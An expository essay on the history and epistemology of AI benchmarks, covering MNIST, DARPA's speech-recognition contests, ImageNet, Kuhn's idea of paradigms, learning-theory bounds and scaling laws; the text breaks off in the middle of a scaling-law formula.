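# Benchmarks in AI research: how they bring order to the field, and what they can show about what a system can do

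## What is a benchmark, and what is a scientific paradigm?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a benchmark is a standard test for comparing computer systems. It consists of a task, a dataset, a scoring rule and a public ranking of the systems that have attempted the task. Researchers have built benchmarks for recognising objects in photographs, translating between languages, predicting the shapes of proteins, answering examination questions and repairing faulty software. They usually argue for a new method by showing that it scores higher than earlier methods on a well-known benchmark.

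Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science, used the word "paradigm" for an achievement, such as Newton's mechanics, that a whole scientific community takes as its model of how to pose and solve problems. The idea is relevant to benchmarks because AI researchers have no settled theory of why their systems work, yet they agree to a surprising degree on what counts as progress, and much of that agreement rests on benchmarks. The details of both ideas determine how far a shared test can stand in for a shared theory, and what a good result shows about the system.

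### The parts of a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) divides a benchmark into four components: a learning problem, a dataset split into two parts, a metric and a leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, a 1990s benchmark for reading handwritten digits, which is small enough to describe almost completely.

The learning problem fixes what a system receives and what it must predict. In MNIST, the system receives a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image of a single handwritten digit and must output which digit from 0 to 9 it shows. This task leaves out most of what people mean by reading. It has no words, no crossed-out figures and no option to answer "illegible".

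The dataset pairs each example with its correct answer, or label. According to LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, it has 60,000 examples for training and 10,000 for testing. The images came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, NIST's training digits came from two thousand Census Bureau employees and its test digits from five hundred high-school students, so a program was trained on one population of writers and tested on another. MNIST's makers fixed this by mixing the two sources before splitting them. According to the original account, reprinted in Yadav and Bottou's *Cold Case* (2019), they also put the digits of 250 students in the training set and those of the other 250 in the test set, so that a program could not benefit from having already seen a test student's handwriting.

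A metric turns a system's answers into a number. MNIST uses accuracy, the share of test images that the system labels correctly, or equivalently the error rate, the share it gets wrong. Every mistake counts equally, whether the digit was a scrawl or a clear 3. A bank that reads cheques might well prefer a different metric.

The last part of a benchmark is the leaderboard. Yann LeCun, one of MNIST's makers, kept an informal one on his website for several years, and *Datasets* reproduces it as it stood in February 1999. A linear classifier, which does little more than add up pixel values with a fixed weight for each, misread 12% of the test images. The best entry, a combination of several neural networks called "boosted LeNet-4", misread 0.7%, or 70 images. Methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy, or about 13 mistakes in 10,000 images, and Freiesleben and Zezulka report that researchers regard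 the benchmark as essentially solved.

The four components do not restrict how a system arrives at its answers. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reduces the procedure to a few instructions: split the data, let people do anything they like with the training part, rank the results on the test part, and let them compete. The US defence research agency DARPA made such competitions the norm from the late 1980s.

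### Why the test set stays apart

Training a model means adjusting the numbers inside it, its parameters, until its outputs on the training examples match the labels. A good match on those examples is little evidence that the model can recognise digits. A program that stored all 60,000 training images with their labels, and answered by looking up an exact copy, would make almost no errors on the training set. Given a new image, it would find no copy and have to guess, and would be wrong about nine times in ten. We can distinguish this program from one that recognises digits only by testing it on images from outside the training set.

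Duda and Hart, in a 1973 textbook that *Datasets* quotes, named the mistake "testing on the training data" and traced it to the very small samples of early research. They also described a less obvious version, in which a researcher repeatedly refines a program in light of its test results. Information about the test set then leaks into the design, even though no test image enters the training data. MNIST offers an unusual chance to check for this. Its test set originally had 60,000 images, but only 10,000 came into general use and the rest went missing. After hundreds of publications over more than twenty years had reported results on the same 10,000, Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the missing 50,000, creating a large set of test digits on which nobody had tuned a program.

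Behind all this lies a difference between the number a researcher can compute and the number a researcher wants. The computable one is the *empirical error*, the average error over the test set:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $D_e$ is the test set, and $|D_e|$ is the number of examples in it. Each example pairs an input $x_i$ with its correct label $y_i$, and $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer. The function $\ell$ assigns a penalty to each answer. For MNIST the penalty is 1 for a wrong digit and 0 for a right one, so 70 mistakes in 10,000 images give an empirical error of 0.007.

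What the researcher wants is the *expected error*, the average over the whole population from which the test examples came:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over random draws of an input $X$ and its label $Y$. Nobody can calculate this average directly, since that would take an unlimited supply of labelled digits. *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Edinburgh, describes it as the expected loss on a random future example, and the test set as a way of estimating it by sampling. Opinion polls similarly use a thousand interviews to estimate the views of an electorate.

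Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together justify the step from the first number to the second. The test data must be independent of the model, so the model can't have been trained on it. The examples must be drawn independently from the same population, and there must be enough of them. These conditions aren't strictly necessary, and weaker versions sometimes suffice, though they usually require a larger test set.

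The size condition matters more than the figures on a leaderboard suggest. For an error rate of 0.7% on 10,000 images, the standard formula for sampling error gives a 95% range of roughly 0.54% to 0.86%. Two other entries on the 1999 leaderboard had error rates of 0.8%, which is inside that range. A lead of ten images is therefore weak evidence that the winner would also make fewer mistakes on new digits. Because all the programs were tested on the same images, comparing their results image by image could give a more precise answer.

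The condition about the population matters even more for interpretation. MNIST's expected error is for digits written by American census employees and students, scaled and centred in a small frame, and can't be assumed to hold for other handwriting. An earlier collection from the US Postal Service was harder for programs, and *Datasets* notes that people cannot recognise a fair number of its digits either. Any wider claim, such as that a program "can read numbers", needs different evidence, which psychologists discuss as construct validity.

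### Language models and agents

A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. At each position, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token serves as the correct answer. Developers then usually train the model further on sample dialogues, people's ratings of its replies, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. To use the finished model, a person writes some text, called the prompt. The model produces a next token, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete.

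Testing such a model can be as simple as putting an exam question in the prompt. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and a scoring program compares the model's choices with the answer key. MNIST works in a similar way with pictures, but the division between training and test data is much less reliable for these newer models. Their developers train them on text from a very wide range of sources, and as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems points out, the people who run a test neither know nor control what that text contained. If it included the test questions or close copies of them, which researchers call contamination, the test data are not independent of the model and the first of the three conditions fails.

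Agent benchmarks, unlike question sets, require the model to act. Software often called a scaffold runs the model's output as commands on a computer and returns the results to the model as text. This repeats until the model stops or reaches its limit on time or money. A typical task is to fix a bug in a large program. The scorer runs automatic checks on the changed program and ignores what the agent wrote about the fix. Many different fixes may pass, including some that do not remove the bug. The score depends on the scaffold and the limits as well as the model, so two teams can publish different results for the same model without either making a mistake.

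### Kuhn's vocabulary

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) traced his idea of a paradigm to a year he spent mostly among social scientists. He noticed how openly they disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate. Physicists and chemists seldom had such disputes, though he doubted that they had firmer answers to these questions. He concluded that they shared paradigms, which are achievements that everyone in a field recognises and that for a time supply its model problems and solutions.

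The second chapter of Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, "The Route to Normal Science", describes a field without a paradigm. Before Newton, writers on optics belonged to rival schools. Some took light to be particles coming from objects, others a change in the medium between object and eye, and others an interaction of that medium with something the eye emitted. Each school gave most weight to the observations its own theory explained best, and each author had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. Kuhn considered these writers scientists, but thought their combined efforts produced something less than science, because they spent much of their argument answering other schools.

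Research on electricity went through the same stage in the early eighteenth century, until Benjamin Franklin's theory united the field. The theory succeeded because it explained effects that researchers found striking, above all the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge, better than its competitors did, though it could not fully explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. In Kuhn's account, a paradigm is impressive enough to attract a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. Once researchers on electricity agreed on the foundations, they could build specialised instruments and study narrow questions in detail.

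Critics complained that Kuhn used "paradigm" loosely; one counted at least twenty-two uses. In a 1969 postscript, he separated two main senses. The broad sense covers everything members of a scientific community share, including theories, values and techniques. The narrow sense, for which he proposed the word "exemplar", is a concrete solved problem that students learn from and imitate, such as the inclined plane in physics. On his account, much of a physicist's skill is the ability to see a new problem as similar to one already solved, and no written rule fully captures that skill. Scientists can therefore agree on their paradigm while disagreeing about why it works, or without ever having asked. Kuhn also withdrew his suggestion that early schools had no paradigms. He now thought they had paradigms, but not the kind that identifies solvable problems and gives clues to their solution.

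Work under an accepted paradigm is *normal science*, which occupies most scientists for their whole careers. Kuhn compared it to solving puzzles. A jigsaw puzzle has a guaranteed solution and rules about how to reach it, such as using all the pieces and not forcing them. Curing cancer is far more important, but it may have no solution, so it may not be a puzzle in Kuhn's sense. Normal scientists choose problems that the paradigm gives them reason to think they can solve, and when a scientist fails, colleagues blame the scientist rather than the theory. Kuhn thought this narrowness was productive because it led people to study small parts of nature in a depth they would otherwise never have attempted.

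Kuhn uses the word *anomaly* for a case where nature does not behave as the paradigm has led people to expect. One of his examples is the screen that glowed in Wilhelm Roentgen's laboratory in 1895 when it should have stayed dark, which led to the discovery of X-rays. Most anomalies do little harm to the paradigm. For sixty years, calculations from Newton's theory gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the earth, and few astronomers worried; in 1750 Alexis Clairaut found that the error lay in the mathematics. A *crisis* begins when an anomaly resists the field's best people for so long, or touches something so basic, that scientists start to alter the paradigm in incompatible ways and no longer agree on what it is. Astronomy before Copernicus had reached this point, as each repair to Ptolemy's system produced a discrepancy somewhere else.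 A crisis ends when ordinary methods solve the problem after all, when scientists set it aside for a later generation, or when a new paradigm replaces the old one, which Kuhn calls a *scientific revolution*. He insisted that contrary evidence alone never makes scientists drop a paradigm, because they must also have another to adopt.

### What a reader may want from a score

People use benchmark scores for different purposes, which require different evidence. An engineer choosing between two programs for reading postcodes only needs to know which is better. Both may do somewhat worse on real envelopes than on the test, but the engineer will still choose correctly if the program that did better on the test also does better in use.

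A postal service deciding whether to replace its human sorters with a program must answer the harder question of what the program can do. Knowing which program ranks first doesn't help, since the best of ten may still be useless. The score itself matters, and so does whether the program would do as well under conditions the test did not include, such as wet ink or foreign handwriting. Researchers use the word *capability* for what a system can do, whether or not it does so on a given occasion, and a single test result shows only what it did on one occasion.

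A benchmark score does not show how a program gets its answers. Five entries on the 1999 MNIST leaderboard had the same error rate, 1.1%, but three of them worked in quite different ways. One compared each new image with stored examples and classified it by the closest matches, using a measure of distance that ignores small shifts and tilts. Another, a support vector machine, separated the digits with boundaries in a space of combined pixel values. The third, LeNet-4, was a neural network that passed the image through successive layers of small filters, and the remaining two entries were variants of it. We know about these differences only because the people who built the programs published their methods. Publishing the method would not fully explain how a large language model gets its answers, because training produces billions of parameters whose workings even the model's developers do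 not understand in detail. Researchers in the field of interpretability study a model's internal activity to work out how it computes its answers.

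## How did benchmarks come to organise AI research?

Histories of AI usually begin with a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. Its organisers proposed that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. But they had no shared idea of what intelligence was, and according to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), the leading figures soon built research programmes that had little to do with one another.

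### Rival schools and trusting funders

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, at Carnegie Mellon, wanted programs to reason the way people do. Their Logic Theorist proved theorems using rules of thumb instead of trying every possibility. John McCarthy, at Stanford, thought programs should reason using formal logic. Marvin Minsky, at MIT, expected intelligence to emerge from many limited modules interacting. All four wrote programs that manipulated symbols. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, instead developed the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned from examples.

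These researchers had no good way to find out who was right. Some wanted systems that resembled the brain, while others wanted systems that resembled the mind or were mathematically rigorous. Nobody understood the brain or the mind well enough for a resemblance to either to settle much. Each school demonstrated its programs on small problems, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle or a virtual world of blocks, but success there rarely carried over to larger problems, because the number of possibilities a program had to consider grew exponentially. Even a mathematical proof could seem to settle more than it did. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that perceptrons could not solve a certain class of simple problems, and interest in neural networks collapsed. It recovered in the 1980s, when researchers showed that networks with additional layers could solve them.

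Without a way to measure progress, early AI researchers promised quick results. Simon predicted in 1957 that a program would be world chess champion within ten years. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that in 1966 Minsky and Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of an artificial visual system.

The main funder, DARPA, was in no position to object. The agency, then called ARPA, followed the maxim of J. C. R. Licklider, who directed its early computing work, to fund people, not projects. In 1963 it gave MIT $2.2 million, more than $20 million in 2023 money, and for three decades it sent grants of two to three million dollars a year, with few conditions, to leading figures at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Edward Feigenbaum, a student of Simon's, remembered meetings at which grant holders helped the agency plan its next year or two of projects. When grant holders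 explained the military value of their work badly, agency staff wrote the explanations for them.

A history that DARPA later commissioned, quoted by Koch and Peterson, describes how programme managers judged research results in the 1980s. The managers lacked the technical knowledge to assess the research, so they watched whether a speaker seemed nervous and whether the other grant holders in the room looked interested. The other grant holders could have told them more, but kept a "code of silence" to avoid embarrassing one another.

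This arrangement lasted until the failure of expert systems, programs that applied if-then rules to facts that specialists had entered by hand. They did well on narrow jobs, such as interpreting mass spectrometer output, and investors put large sums into more ambitious versions. But one medical program diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system, because nobody had entered the connection between such diseases and a patient's sex. By the late 1980s start-ups were closing, and funders had stopped giving grants without conditions.

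### Pierce's complaint and DARPA's answer

Speech recognition had lost credibility much earlier. John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the team that built the first transistor, chaired a committee on machine translation that reported in 1966. The report was polite, but Liberman (2015), in *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works*, says that funders understood its implied criticism and that US money for machine translation disappeared for more than twenty years. In 1969 Pierce criticised speech recognition more bluntly in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, comparing the field's appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline.

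His letter made two complaints. The first was that no machine could type whatever it heard unless it knew English about as well as a native speaker. The second was that speech researchers weren't doing science. In his view, the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and nobody learned anything definite from it. "The work has been an experience, not an experiment," he wrote. The second complaint would have applied even to a field with excellent prospects, because a funder still could not have told the good projects from the bad.

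DARPA tried speech recognition once more in 1972, with a project based on the symbolic AI of the time, and cancelled it in 1975. By Liberman's account, the US then funded no research on speech recognition or machine translation until 1986.

The sources disagree about who found the solution. Koch and Peterson credit Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, who in 1985 proposed a competition to transcribe recordings that no team had heard before. Liberman, who once ran the linguistics department at Bell Labs, credits Charles Wayne, who was on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency. DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of a workshop that March, identifies Commander Sears as the manager of the speech programme. That fits Koch and Peterson's version, in which Wayne took up Sears's idea and organised the first competition.

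The procedure, now known as the common task method, went roughly as follows. The organisers consulted researchers and published a detailed definition of the task. The National Bureau of Standards, soon to be renamed NIST, wrote and released the scoring software. The teams received one set of recordings for training and another for trying out ideas, and the organisers held back a third for the official test. After each test, every team had to explain its methods to DARPA and to its rivals.

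Each step answered part of Pierce's second complaint. Teams could not raise their scores by sounding confident, because a neutral body calculated the scores from unfamiliar recordings. Because the teams had to reveal their methods, others could learn from failed systems as well as successful ones. According to Liberman (2011), in *Reproducible Science at AAAS 2011*, the whole arrangement began as an attempt to guard against fraud.

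Few people welcomed the programme of regular tests. Sceptics objected that you can't turn water into gasoline, whatever you measure, and one researcher compared the tests to being back in first grade. Researchers took part because there was little other funding. Church and Hestness think that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time (*A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, 2019).

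### The speech competitions

Koch and Peterson describe a first contest in 1987 between two systems. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon entered a rule-based system, and BBN, a research company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, entered a statistical one called BYBLOS.

The rules in the Carnegie Mellon system were knowledge about English that people had written down. A paper by the team in DARPA's 1987 proceedings describes how a program used more than 150 of these rules to expand a dictionary of pronunciations. One rule covered words like "Columbia", whose ending a speaker may pronounce as two syllables or one. The system looked for likely syllables in the speech and matched the sounds around them against the dictionary.

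BYBLOS used hidden Markov models. Such a model treats a speech sound as a short chain of states, each with some probability of producing a given slice of sound and some probability of passing to the next state. Training adjusts these probabilities to fit a set of recordings. BBN's method needed only the recordings and a list of the words in them, so nobody had to mark by hand where one sound ended and the next began. To recognise a sentence, a system of this kind looks for the most probable sequence of words:

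$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_{W} \; P(A \mid W)\,P(W)$$

Here $A$ is the recording and $W$ is a candidate sequence of words. The first factor, from the hidden Markov models, is the probability of that recording if someone spoke those words. The second, from a model of the language, is the probability that anyone would say them. There are far too many sequences to check them all, so most of the programming effort went into discarding unlikely ones early without discarding the correct one.

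The statistical system transcribed slightly more words correctly, which surprised everyone involved. This might have been luck, but DARPA invited five more teams the following year, and the statistical approach beat the rule-based system decisively. Koch and Peterson, who report these results, give no scores for either year, so it is hard to judge how large either margin was.

BBN also helped to set the tests in which it competed. According to *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition* (Schwartz, Barry and colleagues, 1989), BBN's final report to DARPA, the company took on the job of specifying and trying out the standard test conditions because its BYBLOS system was the first in the programme to work reasonably well. BBN helped to design the shared recordings, in which people read out questions and commands about naval operations from a vocabulary of 1,000 words.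 It also documented three levels of difficulty, which fixed how much help a system could get from grammar. At the hardest level, any of the 1,000 words could come next, while at the easiest only about ten could, on average.

This suggests that the referee was a little less neutral than it is made out to be, but not that the contest was rigged. The research sites and the Bureau of Standards had agreed on the rules, and the same team won again the next year against more competitors. Koch and Peterson's account, in which the winner got the grant, is also a little too simple. BBN's contract with DARPA ran from April 1985 to July 1989, which covers both competitions and the two years before them.

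Researchers had known about hidden Markov models since the 1960s. John Makhoul, who helped to build BBN's system, told Koch and Peterson that linguists with theoretical interests had dismissed the models as "dumb engineering". That was a reasonable criticism of the models as a theory of language, and no number of correctly transcribed words could have refuted it. The contest replaced it with the narrower question of which system got more words right, and the two sides could accept an answer to that without agreeing on anything else.

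The shared tests also settled smaller questions, producing the kind of knowledge that Pierce had complained speech research lacked. Schwartz and colleagues found, to their surprise, that BYBLOS did best with a dictionary that gave only one pronunciation for each word, even though English speakers pronounce many words in several ways. Extra pronunciations made different words harder to tell apart, and the statistical models already captured most of the variation. BBN told Carnegie Mellon, whose newer Sphinx system improved greatly once its builders had removed the alternative pronunciations.

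Another of BBN's experiments suggests why probabilities had an advantage over rules. The company compared two grammars on new sentences. One allowed only pairs of neighbouring words that could occur in the sentence patterns behind the shared recordings. The other allowed every sequence but gave some a much higher probability than others. The error rate was 22% with the first grammar and 10% with the second. Part of the difference arose because the new sentences contained word pairs that the first grammar ruled out, so the system could not recognise them correctly however clearly they were spoken.

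The contest's result applied only to a narrow range of sentences, though. BBN's staff had written about 1,000 sentences, turned them into patterns in which, for example, one ship's name could be swapped for another, and generated roughly 2,850 sentences from the patterns. They warned that someone who knew the subject and used the same vocabulary would probably say things the patterns could not produce. The scoring was also crude, because it counted a mistake in a ship's name the same as a mistake in "the".

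### From speech to ImageNet

The method spread partly because researchers came to like it. The scoring software was public and automatic, so a team could change its program and see at once whether the score went up. Liberman recalls that people who had objected to being tested twice a year began testing themselves every hour. Research groups joined even without DARPA money because taking part gave them access to the data and to everyone else's methods.

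Liberman illustrates the change with two conferences. At the first Conference on Applied Natural Language Processing, in 1983, none of the 34 presentations used a published dataset or a formal measure of success. At the 2010 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, all 274 presentations used published data and published evaluation methods. These are only two meetings, and the first had an applied focus, but the choice of examples is unlikely to explain a shift from none to all.

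Other fields followed. DARPA and NIST started an annual contest in searching text collections in 1992, and Bell Labs researchers released MNIST the next year for anyone working on computer vision. Conferences began to run competitions without government involvement, some with prizes from companies. Eventually a paper submitted to a major machine learning conference more or less had to beat the previous best score, although doing so did not guarantee acceptance.

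For a long time this competition did not favour any one method. Decision trees were fashionable in the 1980s and early 1990s, support vector machines in the mid-1990s, and certain Bayesian models, which represent uncertainty with probabilities, in the 2000s. According to Koch and Peterson, scarce data and slow computers kept these methods reasonably close in accuracy, so researchers could prefer one because it was easier to explain or had better mathematical guarantees. Neural networks had returned, but training them was slow and unreliable, and by the early 2000s they had fallen behind again.

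ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs labelled with the objects in them, changed that. It was far larger than any earlier academic dataset, and its makers could afford it only by paying online workers very low rates to label the photographs. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, a neural network called AlexNet beat every other kind of program by more than ten percentage points. Its design was nearly the same as that of a network Yann LeCun had built in 1989. The main novelty was training it on graphics cards, chips made for video games that perform many calculations at once. This allowed AlexNet to have 60 million parameters, where LeCun's network had about 10,000.

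Researchers learned from the result that an old design improved a great deal when they made it much bigger and gave it much more data. They could not easily do the same with rival methods, which gained less from graphics cards and large datasets. Google, Facebook and other companies had plenty of both and invested heavily in this approach.

### Did benchmarks cause the turn to deep learning?

Koch and Peterson most want to explain the rise of deep learning, the use of large, many-layered neural networks. They interviewed 45 people, including DARPA and NIST officials who introduced the competitions, engineers from Bell Labs and BBN, and researchers at Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They also read archives, including Feigenbaum's papers at Stanford. Finally, they analysed about 90,000 papers published from 1993 to 2018 in 14 leading conferences and other venues. They searched these for keywords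 from five approaches to AI and estimated how fast new papers on each were appearing.

Research on neural networks began to grow rapidly in 2013, the year after AlexNet. The number of papers on other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, and they think benchmarks helped to produce it. If a paper needs a record score, the safest plan is to improve the current best method slightly.

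A later version of the study, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, proposes a more specific mechanism, in which benchmarks and deep learning strengthened each other. Benchmarks reward accuracy, and large neural networks were the most accurate methods. Those networks are also opaque, so reviewers found it harder to judge a paper on other grounds, such as whether it explained why its method worked. They therefore relied more on the scores, which again favoured neural networks.

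There are some good historical examples of the second half of this loop. Early machine learning papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that learned from little data. Tables showing only accuracy have largely replaced these plots. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models), ended a 2020 paper without explaining why the variants he had tested worked, jokingly crediting "divine benevolence".

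Liberman had described a similar loop for the earlier period. When every program has to interpret the same ambiguous recordings, he argued, guessing well becomes a gambling game that rewards statistical methods. Those methods need as much training data as possible, which makes shared datasets more valuable and draws more people into the contests. Koch and Peterson reached much the same idea by studying a different period, which makes it more plausible, but they also interviewed Liberman, so the two accounts are not independent.

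The evidence for what caused these events is still weaker than the evidence for their order. Counts of papers show when researchers changed direction but not why. The counts begin in 1993, six years after the first speech competition, so they do not cover the field before benchmarks arrived. The interviews cover motives, but many concern decisions made decades earlier, and some of the people interviewed had been on the winning side.

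The timing raises a further difficulty, because benchmarks coexisted with a variety of methods for about 25 years and so cannot have produced a monoculture by themselves. Koch and Peterson acknowledge this, and point to what else changed around 2012: graphics cards, huge datasets and corporate money. All of these arrived within a few years of one another in a single field, and there is no comparable field that had the same chips but no leaderboards. Companies might well have taken up deep learning anyway once it improved their products. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt aptly calls ImageNet "inseparable" from the deep learning revolution, which makes it hard to measure what either contributed.

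### An earlier start

*AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) begins the story a quarter of a century before the speech competitions. Around 1960, several American laboratories were writing programs to read handwritten characters, and each tested its program on its own samples. Bill Highleyman and his Bell Labs colleague Kamentsky asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and transferred the resulting 1,800 characters to punch cards. They then tested other people's methods on this shared set. Bledsoe and Browning's method, which had recognised 78.4% of characters in their own test, recognised 19.6% of the shared set.

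Bledsoe responded by training the method on the writing of 40 of the people and testing it on the other 10. This is probably the first recorded use of separate training and test data. Highleyman offered to post the cards to anyone who would cover the cost, but warned that his collection was incomplete and should serve only as a temporary standard.

So most of the ingredients of a benchmark existed by the mid-1960s, and researchers had combined them without pressure from a funder, because they couldn't otherwise tell whose results to believe. This is evidence that DARPA did not invent the practice. Yet it did not spread across AI at the time. Kenneth Church, a graduate student in the late 1970s, recalls in Church and Hestness that evaluation wasn't something people did, and the 1983 conference supports his account. DARPA's later attempt probably spread because it could offer researchers funding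 when they had few alternatives, while Highleyman could offer them only a box of punch cards.

Companies could also play this part. In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could make its predictions of customers' film ratings 10% more accurate, and released 100 million ratings for contestants to work with. More than 50,000 people from 186 countries took part. Entries were judged on accuracy alone, and the team that won in 2009 did so by combining 104 different algorithms. Netflix never used the full solution because the gain in accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

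## Do benchmarks do the work of a paradigm?

The Netflix contestants shared a set of ratings and a way to score predictions. That kept thousands of teams working on one problem for three years, and they did not have to agree on why people like certain films. Kuhn thought a science got this kind of concentrated effort from a paradigm. AI researchers seem to get much of it from shared tests, although a test differs from a paradigm in important ways.

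### The comparison with Kuhn

Benchmarks most resemble a paradigm in the way they supply researchers with problems. A benchmark is like a puzzle in Kuhn's sense, because every test item has a recorded answer and there are rules about how to reach it, the most important being not to train on the test set. When a method scores badly, researchers usually blame the method, not the dataset. The problems can be very narrow. Moritz Hardt, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, recalls serious rivalry on ImageNet over telling a Blenheim spaniel from a Welsh springer spaniel. More than 15,000 papers have reported results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships.

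Physicists, however, get many of their problems from their theory, while AI researchers get theirs from funders, companies and whoever can afford to label data. Campolo (2025) points out in *State-of-the-Art* that scores alone cannot explain why a field adopts a particular benchmark, since the field has to choose the test before anyone can compete on it.

Benchmarks also provide a sharper criterion of success than the one Kuhn described. In his account, rival schools judge by partly different standards, so arguments between them tend to be circular. In the 1987 speech contest, however, people who wrote rules and people who fitted statistical models both accepted the number of correct words as the measure of success. Hardt calls today's version of this the "iron rule" of machine learning. As Freiesleben and Zezulka explain it, a new algorithm is justified largely by beating the best previous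 score.

A sudden jump in benchmark scores can show that a major change has happened, as AlexNet's did in 2012. Kuhn's revolutions usually begin with a crisis in an accepted theory. AlexNet beat its rivals by a wide margin, but they had not failed at anything a theory said they should be able to do.

The comparison starts to fail here. Newton's theory gave a figure for the motion of the moon's perigee, so astronomers could see that the calculation was off by half. No theory predicts that a given network should classify 76% of ImageNet correctly, so a score of 71% contradicts nothing, and researchers have little reason to publish it. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, complains that researchers underreport negative results, including those that would reveal how a method works. *Position* (2025), which also argues for a change in the field, proposes a "Refutations and Critiques" track because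 machine learning conferences have no official way to correct papers they have already published. As a result, the public record contains many successes and few anomalies.

Benchmarks better fit Kuhn's narrower sense of "paradigm", an exemplar, or solved problem that others imitate. A benchmark alone supplies only the problem, but a benchmark together with a famous winning model comes close to an exemplar. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers copy the settings and code of earlier winners, and sometimes start from the winners' trained parameters.

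Even so, not everyone who tests AI takes the same approach. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, surveyed more than 125 papers and sorted them into six traditions, including benchmarking. People in another tradition look for a system's worst behaviour, often by trying to provoke it. The survey uses "paradigm" more loosely than Kuhn did, for any family of studies with similar aims and methods. But it found failures of communication. For example, regulators ask for "capability evaluations" to learn whether a system is safe to release, while businesses use the same term when they want to learn whether it can take over a task.

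### What learning theory proves

It is a little too simple to say that AI has no theory. Statistical learning theory gives exact results about when a rule learned from examples will hold for new ones. One of the simplest concerns a program that picks its rule from a fixed list of candidates. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule $f$ on the list satisfies

$$R(f) \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln |H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

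Here $R(f)$ is the expected error, $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}(f)$ is the error on $n$ training examples, $|H|$ is the number of candidate rules, and $\delta$ is a small chance, such as 5%, that the guarantee fails. The examples must be independent draws from one population. More examples tighten the guarantee, while more candidate rules loosen it because one of them is then more likely to fit the training examples by luck.

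A program with ten adjustable parameters, each a 32-bit number, can choose among at most $2^{320}$ rules. After training on 60,000 examples, its expected error is at most 4.3 percentage points above its training error, with 95% confidence. For AlexNet, with 60 million parameters and 1.3 million training images, the same formula allows a gap of about 2,300 percentage points. No error rate can exceed 100%, so this bound holds but rules nothing out. Mathematicians have found tighter bounds, but *train test split* (2025), a blog post about work by the computer scientist Ben Recht and others, quotes a judgment that such bounds are still "wildly conservative" in practice.

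The same formula does show why a test set works. After training, only one rule is left to check, so $\ln |H|$ is zero and the number of parameters no longer matters. With 10,000 new test images, the expected error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one, however complicated the model. Classical theory therefore justifies the test much better than it justifies the networks that do well on it. Even this justification assumes that researchers fix the model before they see the test results. Hardt observes that statisticians recommended keeping the test set locked away, whereas machine learning researchers published it online.

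Nguyen writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that large networks contradicted two classical expectations. The first was that a bigger model would fit chance patterns in its training data and do worse on new examples, but bigger networks often did better. The second was that training, which improves a network by small adjustments, would get stuck at settings that no small change could improve, even though much better settings existed elsewhere. Training usually found good settings.

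Theorists have since explained part of this. In some cases, for example, error on new data rises as a model approaches the size at which it can just fit its training examples, then falls again as the model grows further. Other theorists study networks of infinite width, which behave much more simply than real ones, and have used them to predict how large the adjustments should be when training real networks of different sizes. Diaz-Rodriguez describes a test of another such prediction, that a very wide network would at first learn almost like a simple linear model. This pattern appeared early in training in experiments on image classifiers, and was clearer in wider networks.

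The field has theorems, a few of which make predictions that researchers can check, but it has no theory that would let a researcher work out beforehand which design will do best. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, notes that doctors also rely on treatments they only partly understand, and nobody calls medicine alchemy. He thinks deep learning is worse off because researchers often cannot tell whether to look for an explanation in single neurons, the interaction of layers, the training process or the data.

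### How much scaling laws add

The nearest thing to a working theory of large models is a set of regularities called scaling laws. They relate a model's loss at the end of training to its size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation. For a language model, the loss is the average penalty for giving a low probability to the token that actually came next. A common form of the law for model size is

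$$L(N) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}$$

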